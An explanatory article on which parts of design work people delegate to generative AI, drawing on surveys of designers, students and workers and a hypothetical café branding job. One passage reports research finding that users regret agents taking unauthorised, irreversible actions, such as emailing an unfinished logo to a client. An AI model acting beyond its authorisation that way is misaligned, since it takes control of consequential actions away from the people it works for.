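# Delegating creative work to AI: which sub-tasks designers hand over, why, and how this changes with use

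## What does it mean to delegate part of a creative task to AI?

Delegating creative work to AI means giving an AI system responsibility for part of a creative job, such as finding references, colouring a drawing or preparing files for a printer. Designers, illustrators and comic authors mostly do this with generative AI, which produces text, images, interface designs or code from instructions. A design project contains many sub-tasks, and a designer who gladly hands over one may refuse to hand over another. Researchers study which sub-tasks people delegate, why they keep the others, and whether these choices change with experience.

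The question of how to split work between people and machines predates generative AI. Paul Fitts addressed it in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, and much of the research that followed compared what machines and people each do well. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, argued that the split should also depend on the role people want AI to play. They gave the example of an aspiring writer, who is unlikely to get the same satisfaction from having a machine do the writing, however good the text.

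### Delegation and use

*Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes delegating a task to AI from using AI, which people conflate in everyday talk. The paper studies product managers at Microsoft, who connect customers' needs with what a software team builds and whose job involves delegating work. It defines delegation as a worker's decision to pass a task to an AI system, along with responsibility for doing it and for the result. Usage follows that decision, when the worker applies the tool to the task.

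The difference between delegating to a tool and using it matters because a log of prompts records only usage. Suppose two designers type the same request for twenty logo ideas. One has decided that the AI will supply the idea, while the other wants to see the obvious ideas in order to avoid them. Their logs look identical, but they have delegated different things. People can also use a tool without ever deciding to delegate, by accepting one suggestion after another until little of the work is theirs. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, forbids this. It requires teams to make every delegation explicit and to be able to give the work back to a person without friction or stigma. This is a rule for how teams should work, and a freelance designer working alone is unlikely to keep a record of each delegation.

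Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegation involves more than dividing up a task, because it also assigns responsibility and authority and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome. One product manager in Ulloa and colleagues' survey, who had handed a newsletter to AI, said the AI was "now responsible but I am still accountable", because the newsletter went out under the manager's name. "Responsible" here means only having the job of doing the task, which an AI system can have, while "accountable" means answering to other people for it.

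### A café job in pieces

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a café that is about to open hires a freelance designer to create its visual identity: the logo, colours, lettering, menu, paper cups and the sign over the door. The work has eight sub-tasks.

- Research. The designer looks at the other cafés nearby, collects reference images and finds out who is likely to come in.
- Framing the problem. The owner asked for "something warm". The designer may decide that the real difficulty is that passers-by take the place for a bakery.
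- Ideas. She comes up with several directions, perhaps one based on the old oven in the back room and another on the street's name.
- Sketches. She draws the directions roughly, to see which ones survive being drawn.
- Colour and layout variants. She tries the same logo in a dozen palettes, and the menu in one column and in two.
- Production files. The sign maker needs vector artwork, the cup printer needs the right colour format, and the café's website needs a tiny version that people can still read.
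- The final choice. One direction goes forward and the others go in a drawer.
- Answering to the client. She presents the work, defends it, and takes the call if the cups come back the wrong shade.

Real jobs are less orderly than this list, since a sketch often sends the designer back to the problem, and the sub-tasks depend on one another. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how a person can finish a sub-task more efficiently by separating it out, but the sub-task then loses its fit with the whole. For example, a palette that looks lovely on a screen may be hard to see on a brown paper cup. Someone then has to review the result against the goal of the entire job and work it back in. Because this takes work, delegating a sub-task always saves less than it seems to when that sub-task is considered alone.

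The pieces also differ in how easily anyone can check them. A production file can be checked against the cup printer's specification, but there is no comparable standard for the logo. Tomašev and colleagues use "design a compelling logo" as their example of a highly subjective task, where success is a matter of preference, so a person has to supply the values and go back and forth over drafts.

### Two scales for how much

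Between keeping a sub-task and giving it away there is a lot of room, and researchers measure the delegation level, meaning how much of the sub-task a person hands over, in different ways. Lubars and Tan gave each person in an online survey one task out of a hundred and offered four degrees:

1. Human only. The person does the task completely alone.
2. Human leads, AI assists. The person does most of the work, and the AI offers recommendations or help when appropriate, for instance when the person gets stuck.
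3. AI leads, human assists. The AI performs the task but asks the person for suggestions or confirmation.
4. AI only. Once the person has assigned the task, the AI makes the decisions and takes the actions, and the person does nothing.

One version of the survey asked people what they would prefer if they were doing the task themselves, and the other asked what they would prefer if somebody else were doing it for them. The café's designer would answer the first version and its owner the second, and they might not agree.

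The other scale comes from a study of 16 digital comic authors. In *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) watched them draft a story, design its main character and draw that character, using ChatGPT for the first two steps and the image generator Midjourney for the third. They sorted each author's use of AI at each step into one of five levels. At "full", the author accepts everything the AI produced, and at "high", the author modifies it slightly. At "middle", the author reworks the AI's suggestions to fit their own idea. At "low", the author has the idea and uses AI only to evaluate it, and at "no", the author doesn't use AI. The researchers called the top two levels entrustment, the middle one collaboration and the bottom two independence.

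Here is how one café sub-task, the colour variants, falls on both scales.

| What the designer does with the colour variants | Level for comic authors | Degree in Lubars and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Mixes every palette by hand | No | Human only |
| Mixes the palettes by hand, then asks a chatbot whether the menu will be legible in dim light | Low | Human leads |
| Asks for a dozen palettes, takes the green from one and builds her own scheme around it | Middle | Human leads or AI leads, depending on how one reads it |
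| Picks one of the dozen and darkens the green a little | High | AI leads |
| Looks at a single generated palette and accepts it as it stands | Full | AI leads |
| Has an agent choose a palette and apply it to every file, and never looks | Full | AI only |

The two scales agree at the lowest level but differ higher up, because the comic levels describe what happens to the AI's output, while the four degrees describe who is in charge during the work. On the comic levels, delegation counts as "full" whether the designer looks at a palette and approves it or never looks, though most clients would think the difference important. The four degrees separate those two cases but group most of the rows in between into two categories. Lubars and Tan report that most of their answers fell into these two shared categories, and they suggest that later studies offer finer choices there.

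The scales also apply to tasks of different sizes. The hundred tasks in the survey were mostly whole activities, such as drawing or painting something. An illustrator who answers "human leads" for a painting might mean a little help everywhere, or no help with the drawing and complete automation of the colouring. The comic study at least partly avoids this ambiguity by assigning a level to each of its three steps.

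Neither scale quite measures delegation in the strict sense, either. The four degrees record a preference about an imagined situation. So does a newer survey item in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, where Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The five answers ran from "none" to "the entire amount", and the researchers call the result automation preference. The comic levels describe usage, because they rest on what comic authors reported after finishing each step. The researchers in the comic study then asked how the authors planned to use AI for that step in future, and those answers come closer to a decision made in advance.

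### Who does it, who leads, who stays, who decides

Both scales run along a single line from the person to the machine, a deeper fault that finer steps would not fix. Wheeler and colleagues split delegation into four dimensions that can vary independently. Execution is how much of the task the AI performs. Collaboration is how far the person stays involved. Leadership is how much the AI directs the activity, and authority is whether a person must still approve, review or be able to overrule important actions. The survey had rating questions about the first three. Authority emerged from the written answers, such as one from a respondent who wanted the AI to act autonomously but also wanted to "approve and review major changes".

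The café example shows how these can vary separately. An agent might export the production files in every format while the designer does something else, with nothing going to the printer until she approves it. The AI then does all the execution, and the designer has almost no involvement but keeps the authority. For the ideas, she might spend an afternoon in conversation with a chatbot, steering throughout while it writes nine words out of ten. For the research, the chatbot could draw up the plan and the questions, and the designer could walk down the street with a notebook and record what she sees. In that case the AI leads and the human executes. None of the four degrees covers this arrangement, because the "AI leads" option assumes that the AI also performs the task.

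People seem to want such mixtures, at least when they imagine them. Wheeler and colleagues found that in about a quarter of the usable written answers, people asked for the AI both to work alongside them and to act on its own.

Authority deserves its own setting because an agent's unauthorised actions can be harder to undo than its bad output. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, traces their regrets about delegating to actions they had not authorised rather than to incorrect output. The café's designer can reject a bad palette at a glance, but she cannot unsend a half-finished logo that an agent has emailed to the owner. Her own authority is also limited, because the owner can reject whatever she approves.

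Delegation also varies in who starts the work and when people make decisions about it. *Human-AI Collaboration* describes an arrangement in which the AI has only a small supporting job but starts it unprompted, by monitoring what the person is doing. For example, a checker could flag unreadable type every time the designer changes the menu. The strict definition puts the decision to delegate before the work, but people using agents keep making decisions as the work proceeds. The evidence for this comes from software development, so it serves only as a comparison. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers chose beforehand whether to delegate, which AI model to use and how much autonomy to grant, then monitored the agent as it worked and decided when to step in. Of these developers, 41 percent used different models at different stages of a job, so a single delegation may involve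 several AI systems.

### What the tools of 2026 can take on

Several kinds of tool cover most of the café job. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can summarise research, propose directions and criticise a draft. Image generators turn a description into a picture. In November, Adobe (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 among the models available in its Firefly studio. Prompt-to-design tools, such as Figma Make, turn a written description into an interface. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on the time Figma Make saves designers and non-designers. Adobe's equivalent, Firefly Builder, is still in private beta. It produces a prototype of a website or app whose elements the designer can edit.

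The fourth kind is the AI agent, which plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. Figma, whose software many designers use to lay out websites and apps, has one that generates, edits and revises designs on the shared canvas, according to The Next Web's *Figma builds its own AI assistant that can design alongside you*. *Figma's AI agent is live, what NZ website buyers should ask* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that the agent left beta on 6 October 2026 with a way for designers to give it written rules about their design library. Figma has charged AI credits for it since that day. Adobe's Creative Agent now works inside desktop programs including Illustrator and InDesign. In a second November announcement, Adobe (2026) previewed connections that let other companies' agents change a designer's project files while keeping the layers editable. Such an agent could fetch a brief from Google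 Docs, do the work in Illustrator and post the result in Slack. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own products, so they show what a designer can ask for but not how good the result will be.

Some of the settings described in the previous section are now software features. Adobe Firefly's Plan Mode lets the user review, edit and approve the agent's plan before it starts, or skip the approval and let it run. Adobe's always-on agents, still in preview, take over recurring work such as sorting incoming files and checking quality, and keep running after the designer has gone home.

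## Which parts of design work are handed over, and which are kept?

Designers give AI the early parts of a project, such as searching, reading and summarising, more often than the late ones. The most detailed numbers come from a survey organised around the Double Diamond, a model from Britain's Design Council that divides a design project into four phases. In Discover, designers do open-ended research on the subject. In Define, they use what they found to state the problem clearly. In Develop, they generate and prototype possible solutions, and in Deliver they test and finish the one they have chosen. In the café example, the walk past the neighbours belongs to Discover, the realisation about the bakery to Define, the sketches and palettes to Develop, and the sign maker's artwork to Deliver.

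Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami (2026), in *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow*, asked 443 designers about each phase of their most recent project. The share who had used AI fell from 71.8 percent in Discover to 65.5 percent in Define, 52.1 percent in Develop and 41.1 percent in Deliver, and about a fifth had used it in no phase. Of those who had used it, 35.1 percent had done so in all four phases, and the others mostly combined the earliest ones. The researchers describe this as use that grows along the workflow one phase at a time. But they questioned each designer only once, so their data show which phases designers combined and can't show the order in which they started using AI in them.

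Designers who used AI in a phase named roughly two tools for it, whether the phase was early or late, but the kinds of tool differed. General chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, made up about six in ten of the tools named for Discover and Define. In Develop, image generators such as Midjourney made up just over half and chatbots fell to 13 percent. Chatbots recovered to about half in Deliver, where AI features inside existing design software, mainly Photoshop, made up another third. The drop in Develop is partly a result of how the questionnaire was designed, since it listed ChatGPT as an option for the other three phases but not for that one, as Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami (2026) acknowledge in a second analysis of the same data, *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers*.

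The sample is also lopsided, with 47 percent of the answers coming from Iran, where designers were less likely to have used AI. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, Facebook and Telegram and asked people to forward the form. The survey may therefore understate AI use among designers elsewhere. The decline across the four phases is harder to attribute to the sample, since the same people answered for all four.

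Surveys that ask a vaguer question may still overstate how steeply AI use drops in the later phases of design. When Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami gave the AI users a single list of design steps, 107 ticked Deliver. When they asked the same people directly about that phase, 182 said they had used AI in it. People apparently forget that they used AI in finishing work until asked, so a survey with one long list of activities probably misses a good deal of late-stage use.

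### Design students in Milan

*A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (Broadbent, 2026) used such a list. In September and October 2025, 280 undergraduate and master's students from all branches of design at the Politecnico di Milano's design school completed a 36-question survey in English or Italian. Broadbent found no significant difference between the two language versions and reports the 223 English answers. Most of the questions came from an Australian survey of university students across subjects. Broadbent added others about the phases of a design project, creativity, and ownership (the feeling that the finished work is one's own).

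Of the students, 71 percent used AI at least weekly for their studies, and they used it mainly to read and write. Asked about specific design activities, 69.2 percent had used it to search for articles, papers and case studies, 67.9 percent to brainstorm, and 65.2 percent to summarise and analyse reports. Only 31.7 percent had used it to generate images, diagrams or technical drawings, 12.2 percent for rapid prototyping, and 5.9 percent to test a prototype. The 0.5 percent for generating code means very little, because the form did not list code as a design activity and only one student wrote it in. On an earlier question about study tasks in general, 38.1 percent had ticked code, formulas or calculations.

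Speed was the students' main reason for using AI. It motivated 63 percent of them a lot or a great deal, compared with 34 percent for making things easier, 28 percent for doing things they could not do otherwise, and 17 percent for improving the quality of their work. The most common reason against using AI was its inaccuracy, to which 71 percent gave a lot or a great deal of weight. "I want to do it myself" was next at 53 percent, followed by ethical concerns at 46 percent. University rules put off 22 percent, and the disapproval of teammates about 5 percent.

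Consistent with their worry about accuracy, most students say they rework the AI's output, with 44 percent always changing or editing it and another 42 percent doing so most of the time. Eighteen percent say they trust it. On the five levels from the comic study, this would put most of their use at "high" or "middle" rather than "full". The answers don't show which of those two levels applies, however, because correcting one date in a summary and rewriting the whole thing both count as editing.

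About 31 percent of the students agreed that they felt less ownership of their projects since they started using AI, while 44 percent disagreed. Similarly, 31 percent agreed that they felt less creative and 40 percent disagreed. Their sense of ownership varied with how they used AI. About 71 percent felt they kept ownership when they used it to check that they had missed nothing, and 61 percent when they used it only to correct their work. The share fell to 50 percent for tasks they would not know how to do and 43 percent for tasks they did not care about.

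Broadbent then looked for links between these feelings and particular activities. Only generating prototypes was significantly linked to a loss of creativity or ownership, while searching the literature, organising research, writing and brainstorming were not. This is the study's most suggestive finding but also one of its weakest, because only 27 students had used AI for rapid prototyping and Broadbent doesn't give the size of the correlation. The correlation also doesn't show which came first. Making a prototype with AI may make students feel more detached from a project, or students who already feel detached may be more willing to let AI build the prototype.

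Broadbent suggests that students deliberately keep the stages they regard as creative, and that they may not count research among them. That would worry a school that teaches research as the foundation of a design. A kinder reading, also consistent with the paper, is that there is now so much to read that students feel they need help with it. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but a second part of the study examines the work more directly.

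In a master's course on research methods, 100 students kept journals of their AI use during two group assignments about water scarcity in Sicily. One assignment was a 20-page report from published sources. For the other, the groups did interviews, site visits and observations, whose subjects included farmers and water utilities. The journal forms broke each assignment into small tasks, such as finding sources, creating an outline or transcribing interviews. For each task, the students recorded which tool they used, how they checked the result and what they added or changed.

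Nearly all the students used AI to find initial information, summarise papers, transcribe and summarise interviews, and polish text. They more often developed their arguments themselves, and most groups interpreted their interviews and observations without AI. The students also planned their fieldwork largely on their own. They did not rely on the tools their teachers had shown them for simulating interview participants, inventing user profiles or generating video. When they used AI for visuals, it often supplied raw material. For example, some had ChatGPT produce a file of coordinates for desalination plants, then shaped the map themselves.

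All of the students reported checking AI-found sources or summaries by hand. This deserves some doubt because the journals were compulsory and, although unmarked, were written for the person who taught the course. The journals are good evidence of what design students consider acceptable to hand over, but somewhat weaker evidence of what they do close to a deadline.

### Sketching, deciding and finishing

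Practising designers are similarly reluctant to use AI in the middle of a project. The newsletter designedminds reported on a workshop in June 2026 at which 31 designers listed the steps of their most recent project and marked each one where they had used AI. Almost all had used it early on, to process transcripts and extract requirements, and again near the end, for stakeholder prototypes and presentations. Use was lowest in between, for sketching, early ideas and the core design decisions. Even people who relied on AI elsewhere tended to do the visual design by hand. The drop is more notable because these were enthusiasts who had signed up for a workshop on AI, and 70 percent of the attendees used it daily.

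The low figure for early ideas seems to conflict with the 67.9 percent of Milan students who brainstormed with AI. Wording probably explains some of the difference. Broadbent's option was "generating ideas and examples", which a student could tick after asking a chatbot for ten examples, without letting the AI choose a direction. The workshop's record grouped early ideas with sketching, which many designers do with a pen.

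Architecture students only partly fit the pattern. *Development and applications of Generative AI in architectural design studios* (2026) reports two rounds of interviews with students who tried the tools in its workshops.

After the workshops, the architecture students used AI actively in the uncertain phases of a design and used it less, or not at all, in the more settled ones. Some modified or recreated the AI's output to keep a personal connection with the work. The workshop designers did not use AI for sketching, although sketching is one of the least settled phases of a design. Skill may explain the difference, since the students valued AI for quick visualisations and for materials they could not make themselves, whereas a practising interface designer can usually draw a screen faster than describe one.

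Designers tend to keep the final polish of a project for themselves. *AI in Design 2026*, published by the technology startup investors Designer Fund and Foundation Capital, surveyed more than 900 designers in over 60 countries. According to Foundation Capital's *How AI is reshaping design in tech* (2026), 81 percent of them rely on their own judgment over AI for final visual polish, 79 percent for creative direction and 71 percent for understanding what users need.

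The table compares the phases. Broadbent's questionnaire did not use the Double Diamond, so the placement of the student activities is approximate. The last column combines the Milan journals, the workshop records and the investors' survey.

| Phase | Designers using AI in it, from Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami | Students using AI for it, from Broadbent | What people tend to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
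| Discover | 71.8% | Searching literature 69.2%, brainstorming 67.9%, summarising reports 65.2%, organising their own interviews and surveys 33.5% | Fieldwork, understanding users |
| Define | 65.5% | Transcribing and analysing user or market research 27.1%, user journeys and scenarios 17.6% | Interpretation, the argument |
| Develop | 52.1% | Images, diagrams or technical drawings 31.7%, rapid prototyping 12.2% | Sketching, core design decisions |
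| Deliver | 41.1% | Development and implementation 11.3%, presentations 9.0%, testing a prototype 5.9% | Creative direction, final polish |

### Have prototypes and code moved across the line?

The students' 12.2 percent for prototyping is very low compared with the workshop, where nearly everybody used AI for it. This is partly because the tools changed quickly. In *AI Assistance for UX*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 359 papers on AI for user experience (UX) work, the design of how people interact with a product. They had seen no AI tool that a significant part of the profession had adopted, and they found that researchers often overlooked what UX designers cared about, such as building empathy with users and designing a flow across several screens. Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami summarise a 2024 study in which 12 UX practitioners used ChatGPT for four to six weeks and found it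 useful for guidelines, user profiles and simulated stakeholders, but weak at prototyping. *The role of large language models in UI/UX design* (Ahmed and Imran, 2025) describes an earlier survey of 123 Brazilian designers that found limited adoption, mostly for efficiency rather than creative work.

In vibe coding, a user describes what they want in ordinary language and an AI writes the code. For *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), Li, Hou and colleagues interviewed 22 people that May and June, including nine interface designers, four software engineers and two product managers. All of them had used such tools, so the study doesn't show how common the practice was. Participants set up the context and the idea, had the AI generate a result, debugged it by hand, and then tested and reviewed it, often returning to an earlier step. The interface designers mostly made interactive prototypes,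 layouts and refinements, while the engineers produced front-end and back-end code.

Many of the 22 kept vibe coding to personal projects and early prototypes rather than production, complaining of unreliable code and trouble fitting it into existing systems. They tied ownership to setting the intention and much less to writing the code, a view worth comparing with the Milan correlation. A professional who thinks this way can have AI build a prototype and still call it hers, whereas a student who is learning to build one may feel that the AI has done what she came to do. Neither study tested this.

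Later surveys of people who design software show much more prototyping with AI. Designlab, which sells design courses, surveyed more than 200 designers in late 2025 for its *AI in UX & Product Design 2026 Survey Report* (2026). The share using AI for prototyping and wireframing was 57.3 percent, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. The newer figure includes everyone who did so at least occasionally, and only about a quarter did so often or always. Use remained lower for visual design and testing.

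*AI in Design 2026* (2026), a survey by the investor Designer Fund, reports that weekly use of AI for design tasks rose from 54 to 91 percent in a year, and that 75 percent of designers use it daily. Half had shipped AI-generated code in products that customers use. According to Foundation Capital, 43 percent say their companies expect working prototypes, and 36 percent say projects now start with a prototype instead of a brief.

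These figures are probably too high. The sample is self-selected, and designers who answer a survey about AI from two technology investors are likely to use it more than those who ignore the invitation. The publishers also have an interest in the results, since Foundation Capital has invested in Stripe and Framer, two of the companies whose design teams appear in the case studies. The rise from 54 to 91 percent in a year compares different samples. Foundation Capital's *The State of AI in Design*, the previous edition, surveyed nearly 400 designers, and the new one surveyed more than 900. The change in respondents could explain some of the 37-point rise, but hardly all of it.

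A larger survey from the same spring, UX Tools' *State of Prototyping* (2026), found a more divided profession. It collected 1,478 answers from designers and other builders between 14 March and 6 April 2026, through UX Tools' newsletter, social media and sponsors. Of the respondents, 37.7 percent said they spent none of their building time on vibe coding, while 43.8 percent said they spent about half or more. Among design engineers, who both design and program, 80.9 percent spent that much, compared with 35.0 percent of designers without management duties.

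In the same survey, 34.2 percent of respondents treat AI output as a first draft to edit heavily, and 29.2 percent use it only for exploration. Another 24.7 percent ship it after a review, 8.1 percent ship it after minor tweaks, and 1.4 percent trust it with no oversight. Most respondents hand over the drafting but still decide whether the result is good enough.

One awkward result comes from a comparison of 337 designers by role, in which Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami estimated that a typical interface designer had an 87.2 percent chance of using AI in Define but only a 43.9 percent chance in Develop, the prototyping phase. This was the steepest fall of any role. The answers date from August 2025 to February 2026, so most predate the spring surveys. The sample was not recruited from AI enthusiasts or readers of a tools newsletter, so it may represent ordinary designers of that period better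 than the investors' figures do. Code-generating tools made up only 5.8 percent of the tools that designers in the full sample named for Develop, but the form offered none of them as a tick box.

Taken together, the surveys make it likely that delegation has spread into prototypes and code among people who design software, fastest in startups and among those who already program. They still delegate research and text. Some of the delegated work is new to designers. In the investors' survey, 65 percent said they had taken on more product or engineering tasks. A designer who ships AI-written code has often handed over a job that used to belong to an engineer, and she may handle her previous sub-tasks just as she did before.

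### Why the trades differ

Much of the difference between groups comes from what each has to produce. Students in a research course produce reports, and a language model is good at finding and condensing text. They also have deadlines and marks, and their work is partly meant to teach them, which gives them a reason to keep the argument and the interpretation. An interface designer's finished product is made of code, so an AI-written prototype can be developed into the final product. Interface designers also have AI features in software they already use. These features, led by Figma's, made up 29.1 percent of the tools they named, compared with 18.4 percent among industrial designers.

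Industrial designers, who shape physical objects, show the reverse. They named image generators about twice as often as interface designers did (20.9 against 10.6 percent of the tools), and mostly used them in Develop. A picture of a chair is a quick way to explore ideas, but the designer still has to work out how to make the chair itself. Fewer industrial designers used AI at all, 73.9 percent against about 88 percent in the other two roles. Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami found that this lower use was associated with working on physical products. Role made no significant difference once they controlled for project type and country, although role and project type overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate.

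An image generator that gives an industrial designer a reference would give an illustrator the picture the client is paying for, so illustrators would probably hand over the parts around the main figure, as some painters do with backgrounds and references. This is an inference from other trades, since the survey by phase did not count illustrators as a group. It included only 40 graphic designers, and the researchers left them out of the comparison of roles.

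Ease of checking probably matters too, since an illustration is as hard to check as the café's logo. designedminds gives this difficulty as one possible reason designers make little use of AI in the middle of a project, and a lack of skill in using it there as another. The step-by-step records cannot show whether designers keep a task by choice or because they have not yet learned to use AI for it.

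## What makes people willing to hand any task to AI?

Research on delegation outside design covers tasks from booking flights to diagnosing flu, and some of the reasons people have for keeping those tasks probably apply to designers too. Several later studies build on a framework by Lubars and Tan, who proposed four factors to explain how much of a task a person wants AI to do. Motivation is why the person does the task, difficulty is what the task requires, and risk is what happens if it goes wrong. Trust is the expectation that the AI will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Each factor has components that people can rate separately.

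| Factor | Components |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Intrinsic motivation (the task is fun, interesting or meaningful); goals (the person wants to master the task as well as finish it); utility (the task adds value to their own life or other people's) |
| Difficulty | The social skills, creativity, effort and expertise the task requires; confidence in the ability of whoever would do it |
| Risk | Accountability (someone must answer for a failure); uncertainty (unpredictable conditions are likely to cause one); impact (a failure would do substantial harm) |
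| Trust | Machine ability (the AI can reliably complete the task); value alignment (the AI's actions protect the person's interests and fit their values); interpretability (how much the person needs to understand the AI's reasons) |

Lubars and Tan expected people to delegate tasks they found difficult and keep tasks they cared about. They expected risk to affect delegation through trust, which matters only when someone has something to lose. On this account, the café's designer would hand over converting the logo into the cup printer's format, which is laborious and dull, and keep the sketching, which she enjoys. Printing several thousand cups in the wrong green would be expensive, so she would delegate the cup artwork only if she trusted the AI to get it right.

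### Testing the four factors in 2019

To test the framework, Lubars and Tan recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. They took a hundred tasks from AI research papers, news coverage, descriptions of occupations and daily life, including making art, designing clothes, diagnosing cancer and walking the dog. Each person rated the components for one task on a five-point scale and then chose one of the four degrees, from "human only" (1) to "AI only" (4). People who imagined someone else doing the task did not rate motivation.

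The researchers excluded eight people who had given every component the same rating, leaving 992 usable answers, about five per task in each version of the survey. The most common choice was for the human to lead and AI to help. No task had an average rating of 3.5 or higher, the researchers' threshold for a preference for full automation.

They then calculated the correlation between each rating and the chosen degree. A correlation runs from -1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The table shows every component whose correlation was statistically significant by their test.

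| Component | Doing the task oneself | Someone else doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's ability | 0.520 | 0.593 |
| Trust that the AI shares one's values | 0.481 | 0.522 |
| Social skills required | -0.303 | -0.294 |
| Creativity required | -0.223 | -0.290 |
| Confidence in the human's ability | Not significant | -0.160 |

Trust had by far the strongest correlation with the preference for delegating. Even so, trust in the AI's ability, which had the highest correlation (0.593), shared only about a third of its variation with that preference. The creativity a task requires shared 5 percent in one version and 8 percent in the other.

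The questionnaire's design also partly explains the size of the trust figures. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, with the trust statements immediately before the question about delegation. Agreeing that an AI can reliably complete a task is also close to agreeing to let it do so. Lubars and Tan acknowledge that they may have overstated the importance of trust, because they measured few factors and asked about abstract situations.

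Two of the four factors, motivation and risk, did not correlate significantly with delegation after the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction. They had run 25 tests, enough for about one or two results to look significant by chance, so the correction set a threshold 25 times stricter than usual. Before the correction, some components of both factors showed weak correlations in the expected direction, between -0.10 and -0.14, so motivation or risk may still have a small effect.

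Difficulty did not affect delegation as predicted. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed creativity or social skills, although the framework counts both as forms of difficulty. The effort a task took did not correlate significantly with delegation in either version. Confidence in the human mattered only when someone else was doing the job. The less people believed in a professional's ability, the more AI they wanted that professional to use. The café's owner, for example, might want a hesitant designer to use more AI than the designer would choose to.

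The result for creativity dates from 2019, when the public had no chatbot that could write a passable story and no image generator that could draw a logo on request. Lubars and Tan found that people also trusted machines less with tasks that needed creative or social skills, which were widely considered hard for machines. The negative correlation may therefore reflect reasonable doubt about the machines of the time as much as a wish to keep creative work. A survey from 2019 can't separate the two, and better tools would reduce only the doubt.

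The individual answers suggest that motivation does matter for some tasks. For reading bedtime stories to one's child, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 for intrinsic motivation and 1.8 out of 4 for delegation. For scheduling an important business meeting, the averages were 2.6 and 3.0. People thought AI was nearly as capable of reading the stories as of scheduling the meeting, and they considered the stories less risky. But each average comes from five people, and people given the same task often disagreed. Agreement among those who imagined doing the task themselves was 0.063, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the most contentious tasks.

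### Later evidence on motivation, risk and difficulty

People's motives are clearer when they rate tasks from their own jobs. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) draws on David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", work that the people doing it consider pointless. In the study, 202 American workers rated familiar tasks on five statements, such as that the task felt pointless or that they did it only to satisfy bureaucracy. The researchers combined the five ratings into one score and collected 620 ratings of 171 tasks.

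Workers more strongly wanted AI to do tasks they found pointless. A task rated one standard deviation more pointless, roughly the difference between a typical task and a clearly duller one, scored 0.39 points higher on a five-point question about wanting AI to do it. Workers also thought AI would need less of their help with these tasks. A job title is a poor guide to what somebody will delegate, because the same nurse could rate interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful and recording vital signs as less meaningful. For pointless tasks, workers preferred an AI that was fast, simple and decisive, and they cared less about explanations or imagination.

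AI's abilities don't closely match these wishes. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks, apparently the same ones, and used patents to estimate which tasks AI could perform or greatly speed up. Workers associated those tasks more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and associated tasks that AI could help with less with relationships and meeting people in person. If this holds in design, the tools will often be good at sketching, which the designer enjoys, and less useful for the awkward phone call about the cups.

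Risk seems to affect whether people want to approve an AI's actions. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students used the same AI agent for five tasks and rated each one. Their trust averaged between 3.85 and 3.95 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks but 3.10 for drafting an email. Their wish to approve the agent's actions was at most 2.85 for those three tasks but 4.65 for the email. The students were uneasy about an irreversible action that the agent had not asked them to confirm.

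Newer research uses the same four factors but records what people do. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) tracks which operations users pass to an agent, from reading information, which has few consequences, to deleting it, which is hard to undo. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people delegated tasks such as flight bookings and card payments to an agent that showed them its plan first. The agent was useful when the plan was good and people stayed involved, but people easily lost trust in a plan that was only superficially plausible. A café owner might similarly lose trust when shown a weak logo in an elegant presentation.

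The evidence on difficulty is mixed. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites Jin and Uchida, who found people more inclined to delegate difficult tasks, especially when trust and motivation were high. This supports Lubars and Tan's prediction that people would delegate difficult tasks but contradicts their prediction that motivated people would keep the task. The evidence may be mixed partly because "difficult" covers both cutting out 300 product photographs and finding an idea for a logo. A designer might gladly delegate the photographs but refuse to delegate the idea.

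### What 1,500 workers wanted in 2025

The largest of these surveys, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), includes professional designers. Between January and May 2025, it surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people can do on a computer. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. They first rated how much they enjoyed the task and how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do it. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task for them, if it could do so completely.

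The researchers counted a task as positive if its average rating was above 3 ("moderately"). In arts, design and media, 17.1 percent of tasks met this threshold, compared with 46.1 percent of all tasks. The share was 53.8 percent for computer and mathematical occupations, 51.1 percent for management and 48.4 percent for business and finance, according to PPC Land's *Workers seek AI automation for low value repetitive tasks study finds*. These are percentages of tasks, so they don't show how many creative workers reject AI. A task with an average rating of 2.9 isn't counted as positive, even though the people who do it want, on average, a fair amount of it automated.

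The lists of most and least wanted automation give a better idea of what designers had in mind. Four of the 20 lowest-rated tasks belonged to graphic designers:

- entering information into a computer to create layouts (1.67)
- preparing illustrations or rough sketches and discussing them with clients or supervisors (1.71)
- reviewing final layouts and suggesting improvements (1.71)
- creating designs, concepts and sample layouts (1.78).

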